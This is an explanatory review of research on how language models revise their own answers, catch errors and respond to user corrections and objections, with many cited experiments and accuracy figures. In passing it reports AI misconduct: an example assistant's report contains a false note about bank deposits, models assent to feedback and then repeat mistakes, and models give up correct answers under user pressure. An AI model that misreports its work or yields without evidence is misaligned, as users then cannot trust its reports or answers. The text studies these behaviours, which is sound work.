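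Revision can raise a model's measured accuracy without correcting anything, because automatic graders mark a reply wrong if they can't find its final answer. This happens when the first reply runs out of room before stating an answer and the revision states one. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated such differences in readability from real changes of answer, mostly in models small enough to run on a personal computer. In the 12 pairings of a model with a task where unreadable answers were common, readability accounted for more of the change in accuracy than content did. Revision seemed to do harm with one set of prompts, because the revised answers were often unreadable, and seemed to help with another, because the first answers were.

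The same problem could affect the SAT results. Stav and colleagues told the model in the revision prompt to make sure every variable had a value, so some repairs may have completed unfinished answers rather than corrected wrong ones.

### Over-revision

In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the board and away from others. Stav and colleagues had the models revise only the clues. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A clue rarely contains a clear error the way a sum can, and another clue nearly always looks about as good, so a model with no firm reason to keep its first choice can easily find reasons to switch.

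Haiku changed its choice in only 2% of Hangman turns, which suggests that the problem is specific to this combination of model and game. Frequent changes are not always harmful, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and scored significantly better. Stav and colleagues propose treating a very high revision rate as a warning that the prompt or task description needs adjusting. By contrast, Mistral Large left almost all of its Wordle guesses unchanged, even though it hardly ever won.

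The wording of the revision prompt affects how often models change their answers. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions and tried five ways of asking for a revision. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it the least. With more forceful instructions to switch, models corrected more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones rose by more.

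Models can revise right answers into wrong ones even when the answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and a solution takes seconds to verify. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, had DeepSeek-R1 revise its solutions with Self-Refine, and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. The model made 37 of its 83 right answers wrong and corrected five of its 15 wrong ones. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the same method raised its accuracy from 63.3% to 70.0%, a gain of two problems.

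Another method, in which the model first writes a checklist for the task, reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on the Game of 24 from 86.7% to zero. It seems more likely that the form of the answers changed than that the model lost the ability to do arithmetic. Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model write a general description of the problem and its rules, then solve it again. With that method, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 12 wrong solutions in the Game of 24 and made 11 correct ones wrong.

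### Writing and long documents

Stav and colleagues left out long-form writing because its standards are less clearly defined. When a model revises its own short texts, it seems to stop making changes quickly. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each, with its reasoning mode off. At the setting that minimises random variation, the first revision changed about 6% of the text, and abstracts took an average of 2.6 rounds to reach a version that the next round left unchanged. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten abstracts and chose the last one every time. However, the researchers had told GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and number, so an abstract could become clearer and stop changing while still containing a factual mistake.

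Results are worse when writing has to satisfy strict rules. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions that did not appear in published tests, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. Only 23% of the first attempts passed. Other models flagged the failures, and the original models explained what had gone wrong and tried again, which raised the pass rate to 44%. The pass rate could not have fallen, because the models retried only the failed questions.

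Of the failed retries, 85% repeated the same kind of fault, compared with about 75% expected by chance. For example, o4-mini submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads after wrongly reasoning that it did not come from a published test. On the retry, it defended the riddle and submitted it again. Models built for extended reasoning gained no more from revision than the others did.

A long report gives a model more correct material to damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five research assistants that search the web and write reports with citations in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. In one condition, they told each assistant only to reflect on its report and revise it. They checked both versions against a list of points a good report should cover. Depending on the assistant, the revisions weakened or dropped an average of 8.5% to 20.5% of the points the first versions had covered.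 Only one of the five assistants covered noticeably more overall after revising. Citations also got worse, and 68% of the revised reports from Perplexity's assistant had none.

Writing out a long document again is risky even without any self-criticism. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it back. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or garbled an average of 25% of the content. Python files were the exception, and 17 of 19 models handled them almost without loss. Tools for editing files did not reduce the damage, but the models mostly used them to write files out again. Changing only the faulty passages ought to be safer than rewriting everything.

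### Models that already revise while thinking

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they reply and often check or reconsider their answer along the way, so a separate revision step may start from a draft the model has already revised. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason their strongest model gained less from revision. On the open-answer part of BBEH, revision added 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which started at 80.9%, and 11.7 points for DeepSeek V3.1, which started at 35.3%. Gemini 3 Pro also had fewer errors left to fix. Tie and colleagues found that extra correction methods gave reasoning models only marginal gains and took more time.

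In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often reasoning models' built-in checking changes their answers. They found each place where eight models reached a possible answer while working through five sets of mathematics problems, and treated everything after the first such answer as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, and in most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on the easier problems.

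A more demanding prompt may help models correct more of their errors when they reread an answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes most reflection after an answer as shallow self-monitoring. Prompting for fuller reflection corrected 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had previously failed. All of these cases started out wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often the same prompt would change a right answer to a wrong one.

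Built-in checking is also much less common in some kinds of work. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models that think before answering with similar models that do not. Thinking raised scores by 7% to 11% on a standard set of mathematics problems but by only about 1% or less on two writing benchmarks. The models often verified results and went back to try another approach on mathematics problems, but on writing tasks they mostly planned and hardly ever checked a draft for faults. Liu and colleagues point out that writing has plenty of faults a model could look for, including repetition, factual mistakes and failure to follow the request.

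A general instruction to look again will therefore often make a reasoning model repeat checks it has already made, and it gives the model another chance to abandon a right answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the Game of 24. A separate step is more useful if it asks for a specific check that the model probably skipped. For example, an assistant preparing the shop owner's report may well have added up the two totals several times while thinking, but it is less likely to have gone through the finished report sentence by sentence and compared the note about bank deposits with the list of files it opened.

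## Why models miss their own errors, and what a separate check changes

A model may miss an error in its own work because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it has the knowledge but fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes between these explanations by placing the same error at two points in a conversation.

### The self-correction blind spot

In one version of Tsui's test, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and Tsui starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" for the model to continue. In the other, Tsui puts "The answer is 3" in the user's message, after the question. If a model corrects the 3 in the user's message but not the 3 in its own reply, it can add, so it didn't miss the error for lack of arithmetic.

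Tsui measures accuracy as the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is the proportion of that accuracy that disappears when the error moves from the user's message to the model's reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages and 20% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 75%. If the recovery rate is the same in both places, the blind spot is zero, even if that rate is very low.

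Tsui tested 14 non-reasoning models with downloadable weights on trivial questions, school mathematics and harder mathematics. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Models had much more trouble catching their own errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from outside. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so we should not expect a model to catch two-thirds of its mistakes just because they appear elsewhere in the conversation.

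### "Wait" and the training data

Adding "Wait" after the wrong answer gives a model no new information, but it cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average and raised average accuracy to about two and a half times its earlier level. Every case in the test began with an error, so the test measured the correction rate but not the corruption rate. A similar prompt, "Are you sure?", lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy.

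Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train models to answer questions. The people who write and rate these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely show anyone making a mistake and fixing it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several training collections. The median example contained none of these words in the ordinary collections, compared with 30 in one large collection of text by reasoning models and 170 in another.

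If this explanation is right, reasoning models should have little or no blind spot, because they learned from long texts full of false starts and corrections. Tsui's results match this prediction. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved 88.9% of the school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message and 91.6% when it was in its own reply, so its blind spot was slightly negative. Tsui also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of those examples were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it seems to have learned a habit of correcting itself.

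*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide in ordinary answers. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

### Whether authorship is the cause

Tsui's models did not write the errors that appeared in their replies, so the experiment can't show that writing an error makes a model unable to notice it. Tsui claims only that it matters whether an error is presented as the user's words or the model's.

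Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the effect of a claim's position more closely. They put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In other runs they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool's output or a note from memory. In ten of 12 pairings of a model with a subject, the model explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was repeated in this way. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning hardly helped. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered its rejection rate from 16.7% to 3.3%.

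Final answers barely changed, because the models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Relabelling therefore does more to expose errors than to improve final answers. It also requires someone to know which claim is wrong, since Chen and colleagues chose which claim to repeat.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models favor drafts they actually wrote. Four models wrote drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as to write everything in capitals. For each of 85 failing drafts, a program confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem. The model that wrote the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit, and a different model decided in a new conversation. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models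 rejected 20.4%. The difference could be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if models defended their own writing.

This limits but doesn't refute the claim that authorship itself causes the failure. The sample was too small to exclude an effect of up to about 13 points, and the outside models varied greatly in strictness. More importantly, Guey and Bougault gave each model a specific fix, so the model didn't have to find the error.

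Authorship did matter when models judged whole pieces of code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models were worse at telling working code from failing code when they rated it in the conversation where they had written it than when they rated it in a new one (0.89 to 0.92 against 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The loss disappeared when another model had written the code. Merely telling a model who had written something had little effect on its ratings, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. All these experiments fit the view that models find it harder to spot faults in their own work, but accept a correction readily enough once somebody points one out.

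### The same model in a fresh context

When a model rechecks its work in the same conversation, it has a new instruction but no new evidence. Rechecking can still help because, as *VeriHarness* (2026) points out, a model checking finished work can focus on testing particular claims. But the conversation still contains everything that led to the error, including the reasoning that made it look right.

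The simplest way to remove that reasoning is to give the finished work to the same model in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. One error made a function for counting working days include Saturdays. Claude reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

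| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | The finished work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | Everything so far | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New conversation with the request | The request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | Everything so far and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

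Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found, and F1 combines the two. A review in a new conversation was clearly better than a second review in the original conversation. It beat a single review in the original conversation by only 1.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Song first reported an advantage over all three alternatives, but that result came from the first of the three runs. Song also dropped one run of the single same-conversation review, because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the program that wrote the results file. The remaining comparison is also flawed, because the reviewers in new conversations wrote in English and the others in Korean, while the scoring program compared their findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. The study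 therefore supports the modest advice that anyone who wants a second review should start a new conversation for it.

The best of these reviews still missed more than 70% of the planted errors. A fresh context removes information without adding any, so the model's gaps in knowledge remain. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a related problem with questions about medical images. Every checking model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even though it was not told which model had produced each answer.

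Song used the method on the paper itself. A reviewer in a new conversation found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the abstract that did not match the tables. It missed that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. A later reviewer assigned to check the references found those.

A reviewer with a fresh context can also miss errors that the original context would reveal. A reviewer that sees only the shop owner's report could notice the wrong total, but it could not tell that the note about the bank deposits is false, because the list of files the assistant opened is only in the original conversation.

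### A different model

A model from another company has been trained differently, so it may miss different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had three other models review the same 30 pieces of work. One review by Claude in a new conversation and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just be a better reviewer of this work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did no better than Claude did in a new conversation.

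The larger study by Lu and colleagues gives stronger evidence that a checker helps more when it differs from the model it checks. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and calculated what would happen if a system kept generating answers until a checking model accepted one. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right, so if a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different family of models and smallest when a model checked itself. They shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

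Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Reasoning models, which already check their work while solving, gained little from a separate self-check.

A different checker also has to be capable enough to find the errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) examines how models judge solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three checkers in one comparison, could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. All three caught errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in the others'.

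Nearly all models share some errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A second opinion can therefore repeat the first model's misconception and make it look better supported. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so second opinions may become less independent as models improve.

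### Running the work or looking things up

A test result or a retrieved document can reveal an error that every model makes. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) measures the difference such evidence makes. Seven models wrote programs for three sets of Python tasks, and each program was then revised once with each of two methods. Self-Refine used only the model's own criticism, while Self-Debug also showed the model what happened when the program ran.

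| Method | Combinations that improved | Combinations that got worse | Largest change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debug | 16 of 21 | 0 | +9.57 |
| Self-Refine | 4 of 21 | 16 | −8.07 |

Both methods started from the same first drafts, so luck in the drafts can't explain the gap. Self-Debug rarely broke working programs, probably because the model is less likely to change a program that passes its tests. Self-Refine often broke more programs than it fixed, and used more computation. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* also reports, on a different set of tasks, that Self-Refine doesn't reliably make code more correct.

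Execution helped only when the model used the failure to produce a working revision. It also gives no information about behaviour that no test covers. If the model writes the tests itself, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the program and the tests.

Looking things up can supply a fact the model lacks, such as a new sales tax rate, or show that a reference doesn't exist. The model that wrote the draft often had the same search tools, but *VeriHarness* notes that a checker can aim them at a specific doubtful claim. Comparing several drafts helps find such claims, because if two drafts give different figures, the checker knows which figure to look up. The check will miss errors in the source itself. It will also miss a false claim that appears in every draft, unless the checker has some other reason to look it up.

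### Checking while the model is still writing

An early slip can make everything after it wrong, so checking before the work is finished can help. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that does this for mathematics. As a model writes its solution, the program picks out completed equations and tests whether the two sides agree numerically, which takes about 25 milliseconds per equation. If they disagree, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step and adds a short message that begins with "Wait" and gives the two conflicting values. The model then has to work out the correction itself. The program can interrupt a solution at most three times.

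Elimelech and colleagues tried this with three models on 2,700 problems, five times each. The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text per answer.

| Model | Right without checks | Right with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers in which the program found a fault and stayed about the same among the others, as one would expect if the checks caused the improvement. The program interrupted Qwen3-30B in 53% of its answers, although only 38% of its answers were wrong without the checks. Many of the interrupted answers would therefore have been correct anyway, either because the model would have fixed the mistake itself or because the program raised a false alarm.

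Depending on the model, the program detected a fault in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it. The models then corrected 21% to 51% of those. The program checks each equation without reference to the problem, so it cannot detect a misread question, an unworkable method or a false premise behind a correct calculation. It also misses errors in ordinary prose.

### Tool errors that produce no error message

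An assistant can also make a mistake when it requests data from another program. Suppose the shop owner's assistant needs a list of sales but asks the payment company for a list of payouts, the sums the company has transferred to her bank. The request is valid and returns a tidy table of dates and amounts, so nothing in the reply suggests a mistake.

*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models noticed errors planted in the previous step of a tool-use record. When the right tool had received a wrong value, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed 94% of the time and GPT-4o 86%. When the record showed the wrong tool, Claude noticed only 10% of the time and GPT-4o 23%. The paper explains that invalid values often trigger an error message, while a wrong tool with valid inputs usually returns a normal result.

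Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well notice more errors. These two often chose the right tool next without saying that the previous choice had been wrong. They scored 56% and 59% for the corrected request, far above the rates at which they noticed the error. Like the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment that recalculated a wrong value without mentioning it, they could continue correctly while leaving the mistake in the record.

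The fact that a program runs without error messages is therefore weak evidence that it did the right thing. To catch the payout mistake, the assistant would have to think of comparing the table with something independent, such as the number of receipts issued in January, and then make the comparison.

### Preferences that nobody stated

None of these checks can tell the assistant that the shop owner prefers local time if she hasn't said so. A second model may choose local time where the first chose UTC, and their disagreement would show that there is a choice to make, but neither model's choice is evidence of what she wants. Unless her old reports or messages show her preference, the assistant can learn it only from her.

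## How well models use a user's correction

After the shop owner says that each day should end at midnight local time, the assistant still has to change every figure that depends on the time zone and leave the rest alone.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 10% of the 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, were requests to refine an answer in some way. Some users specified what to change, and others only asked for a better version.

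### Revision with and without feedback

Lee and colleagues tested 34 models on both kinds of request, using 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an essay identified the main phenomenon described in a passage. GPT-4.1 graded every response, and a response passed only if it satisfied the whole checklist.

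Each model answered and then had up to four chances to revise. When working alone, the model received no feedback and could stop early. With guidance, it received the checklist items its latest answer had failed.

| Model | First answer | Four revisions alone | One guided revision | Two guided | Three guided | Four guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 76.4% | 87.9% | 92.3% | 94.7% |
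| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 73.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 76.9% | 89.2% | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 94.3% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 77.7% | 86.6% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 21.2% | 26.4% | 30.1% |

No model gained more than 2.6 points when it revised without guidance. With guidance, 11 of the 34 models passed more than 90% of the problems, and for every model in the table, more than half of the improvement came in the first guided revision. Models with better first answers did not always use feedback better. GPT-5 started ahead of GPT-4.1 but finished 16.5 points behind it.

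Few users give feedback this good. The guidance came from the checklist used for scoring, and the researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the solution. An owner who says only that the Los Angeles figure looks low gives the model much less information.

### Finding the error and fixing it

To see why models achieved so little alone, Lee and colleagues gave two of them the complete checklist without saying which items they had failed. After four revisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 31.3% of the problems alone, 75.8% with the checklist, and 94.7% when told which items it had failed. Llama 3.1 70B passed 4.6%, 48.2% and 69.7%, respectively. Lee and colleagues conclude that these models can often make a fix but struggle to identify what needs fixing.

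A checklist also gives a model the requirements for a good answer, which is different from pointing out a mistake. Including the list in the first prompt would probably have improved the first answers too, as it did in Huang and colleagues' writing task. The result therefore supports stating requirements early as much as it supports correcting drafts later.

When the models received feedback on only half of the checklist, they addressed those items but still struggled with the others. A user who points out one error therefore can't count on the model to fix the rest. If the owner mentions only the time zone, she may get back a report with the right days and the same false note about the bank deposits.

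Pointing to the faulty part of an answer isn't always enough, especially for a weaker model, which may not know how to fix it. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 126 of GPQA's graduate-level science questions, without the multiple-choice options. The model's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 46.0% over nine rounds when the feedback identified the faulty part and suggested a fix, but reached only 15.9% when the feedback identified the faulty part without suggesting a fix.

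Stronger models find more errors themselves, so feedback adds less. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers by OpenAI's o3. One type of error removed an essential detail. For example, a database command for deleting inactive users would delete all users. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. Feedback raised the smaller Qwen3 8B's repair rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

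They also collected 1,000 cases in which real users complained about an answer. Gemini resolved 70% of these without seeing the complaint and 89% after seeing it, while Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain than those for planted errors, because human reviewers agreed only weakly with the model that judged whether each problem was resolved.

Models are also worse at recognising a fix they could not have made themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of Qwen's revisions, only one of which had fixed the planted error. Gemini chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error alone, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. The user who noticed a problem may therefore be a better judge of whether it is fixed than a second model.

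### Corrections that models fail to apply

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to give models nearly ideal feedback. They tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine sets of questions with known answers. When a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and the worked solution if there was one. A filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The first model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds.

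Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. The researchers compared this accuracy with a target, which was the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and three to eight points below it on GPQA.

Most of the remaining failures came from not using clear and accurate feedback. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the questions that Claude 3.7 still had wrong after ten rounds and attributed 63% to 100% of them to this cause, depending on the test and the version of Claude. The 100% figures include AIME, where only a handful of problems remained. In a sample, human reviewers agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels.

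After giving feedback, the researchers also asked the models whether they understood it and whether they would change their view. The models answered yes to each question more than 95% of the time, but some then repeated their mistakes. A reply like "Understood, I'll fix that" therefore tells the user very little about whether the assistant will fix the mistake.

A model's confidence predicts some of this resistance. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and measured how much the final answers varied. Feedback corrected almost none of a model's errors on questions where it nearly always gave the same answer, but 40% to 80% of its errors where its answers varied more. Making the model discard answers it had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target.

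These models date from early 2025, and the best recent models apply exact feedback almost perfectly, at least in simple writing tasks. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write short texts under rules that a program can check. One kind of task required an exact number of words and certain phrases, another required particular words in particular positions, and a third combined a sentence count with banned words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had eight revisions to remove them all.

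| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Differences in the first drafts do not explain these gaps. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both tried to revise Qwen's drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%. Some models hardly adjusted their revisions to the change in length requested. In a separate test, the researchers asked one version of Qwen3 for changes ranging from 10 words fewer to 20 words more, and its typical revision was exactly as long as the draft.

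Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Runs with more repetition in the first four revisions were also much less likely to succeed in the last four. If an assistant returns the same text twice, sending the same correction a third time is therefore unlikely to work.

GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that language models do not inherently fail to apply corrections. But the program in this test reported each fault exactly, and fixing it required no new knowledge. The results therefore give little evidence about whether the same models would act on a vague complaint about an essay or a valid objection to a proof.

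### Damage to the parts that were right

Neither experiment measured how often a correction damages work that was already right. *Feedback Friction* stopped revising an answer once it was correct, so accuracy could not fall. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* also stopped at the first draft that satisfied every rule. RefineBench gives some indirect evidence that lasting damage was rare in its test, because guided scores were high even though a revision that fixed one checklist item and broke another would still fail.

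Choi and colleagues measured damage directly with zebra puzzles, which the model answers by filling in a grid. After each attempt, a program identified up to four wrong cells and gave their correct values. The researchers then tracked three rates separately: the share of correct cells that stayed correct, the share of identified cells that the model fixed, and the share of other wrong cells that it fixed.

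The three small models in this experiment kept more than 90% of their correct cells in every round of an ordinary chat, but they had more trouble fixing wrong ones. As the conversation grew longer, they fixed a smaller share of the named cells, and the share of unnamed wrong cells they fixed eventually dropped below 10%.

That last rate matters whenever a correction affects other parts of the work. If the owner objects to the Los Angeles figure because it uses UTC, the assistant should also recalculate the New York figure and the overall total, because changing only the figure she named would address her objection but leave the report inconsistent.

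Keeping earlier drafts in the conversation has mixed effects. When Choi and colleagues gave the models only the puzzle, the latest attempt and the latest feedback, the models preserved fewer correct cells, but two of the three fixed more of the cells nobody had mentioned. Jiang, Liu and colleagues removed the history from runs in which the model had begun to repeat itself. Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to produce a new draft on its next attempt, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. With some other models and tasks, removing the history made repetition worse. Starting a new conversation is therefore worth trying when an assistant is stuck, though the user should check that the new draft keeps what she had already approved.

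### When the user is mistaken

Users can object to right answers too. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes *unsupported yielding*, in which a model gives up a right answer although the user has offered no new information, from *rational updating*, in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. As the title indicates, measures to reduce unsupported yielding can also make a model worse at rational updating.

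*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more recent measurement, in which the same question changed only 4% to 11% of answers. A false claim from the user had more effect, reversing 13% to 27.5% of correct judgments, depending on the model. The two sets of figures come from different models and tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

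*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without content made models abandon right answers, while neither these challenges nor repeating the question fixed wrong ones. In the terms used for self-revision, the corruption rate is above zero and the correction rate is close to zero, so even occasional yielding lowers accuracy, whatever its starting level. A user who only suspects a mistake would do better to ask how the assistant got its answer, or to ask for a specific check.

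A model's response to one kind of objection is a poor predictor of its response to another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with 11 leading models, comparing each with a version that left out the user's objection. Some objections asserted the opposite answer and others only expressed doubt. The models that changed their answers most in response to one kind were not generally those that changed most in response to the other.

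Huang and Zhang also found that the rate of changed answers alone does not show why a model changes them. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without writing out any working. Objections had several times more effect on questions where the model was close to undecided.

Together with *Feedback Friction*, this suggests that models resist valid corrections when they are confident in a wrong answer and accept mistaken ones when they are unsure of a right answer. An assistant therefore needs to examine the content of an objection, because its own confidence is a poor guide to whether it should change its answer.

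The right response also depends on what the objection is about. If the owner asks for local time, the assistant should switch right away, because she can't be mistaken about which time zone she prefers. If she says that New York took $42,100 in January rather than $41,200, she may be mistaken, perhaps because she is looking at February's dashboard. The assistant should check the payment records again before changing the figure, and tell her if they still show $41,200.

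### Editing the draft directly

When a user describes an error in a chat message, the assistant has to find the passage, interpret the instruction and rewrite the text. Choi and colleagues tested a more direct method, in which the user corrects the error inside the assistant's previous answer and deletes whatever depended on it. The model then continues writing from that point, without the original mistake in the text it reads.

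The study compared the two methods on five sets of reasoning and programming problems, with GPT-5 mini standing in for the user. In a third condition, the model received the edited draft as a chat message, with the whole conversation still in its context. For two of the sets, the table gives the share of problems solved within nine rounds of feedback.

| Model and test | First answer | Chat message | Edited draft sent by chat | Direct edit |
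|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, hard mathematics | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, hard mathematics | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

On GPQA, most of the advantage came from putting the correction into the draft, regardless of how the model received it. On the mathematics problems, continuing from the edited text mattered more. Direct editing also used less computation, because the model did not have to reread a growing conversation or write the correct opening again.

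Some of the gain from direct editing reflects work that GPT-5 mini did for the model by locating the faulty sentence and writing a replacement. But it often did this badly. Only 40.6% of its edits to Gemma's mathematics answers were appropriate, and a knowledgeable person might do better. Direct editing still had an advantage when the feedback didn't explain how to fix the error, though a smaller one. The five models had 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest assistants, which have less trouble applying corrections. Most commercial providers also don't let users continue a reply from edited text.

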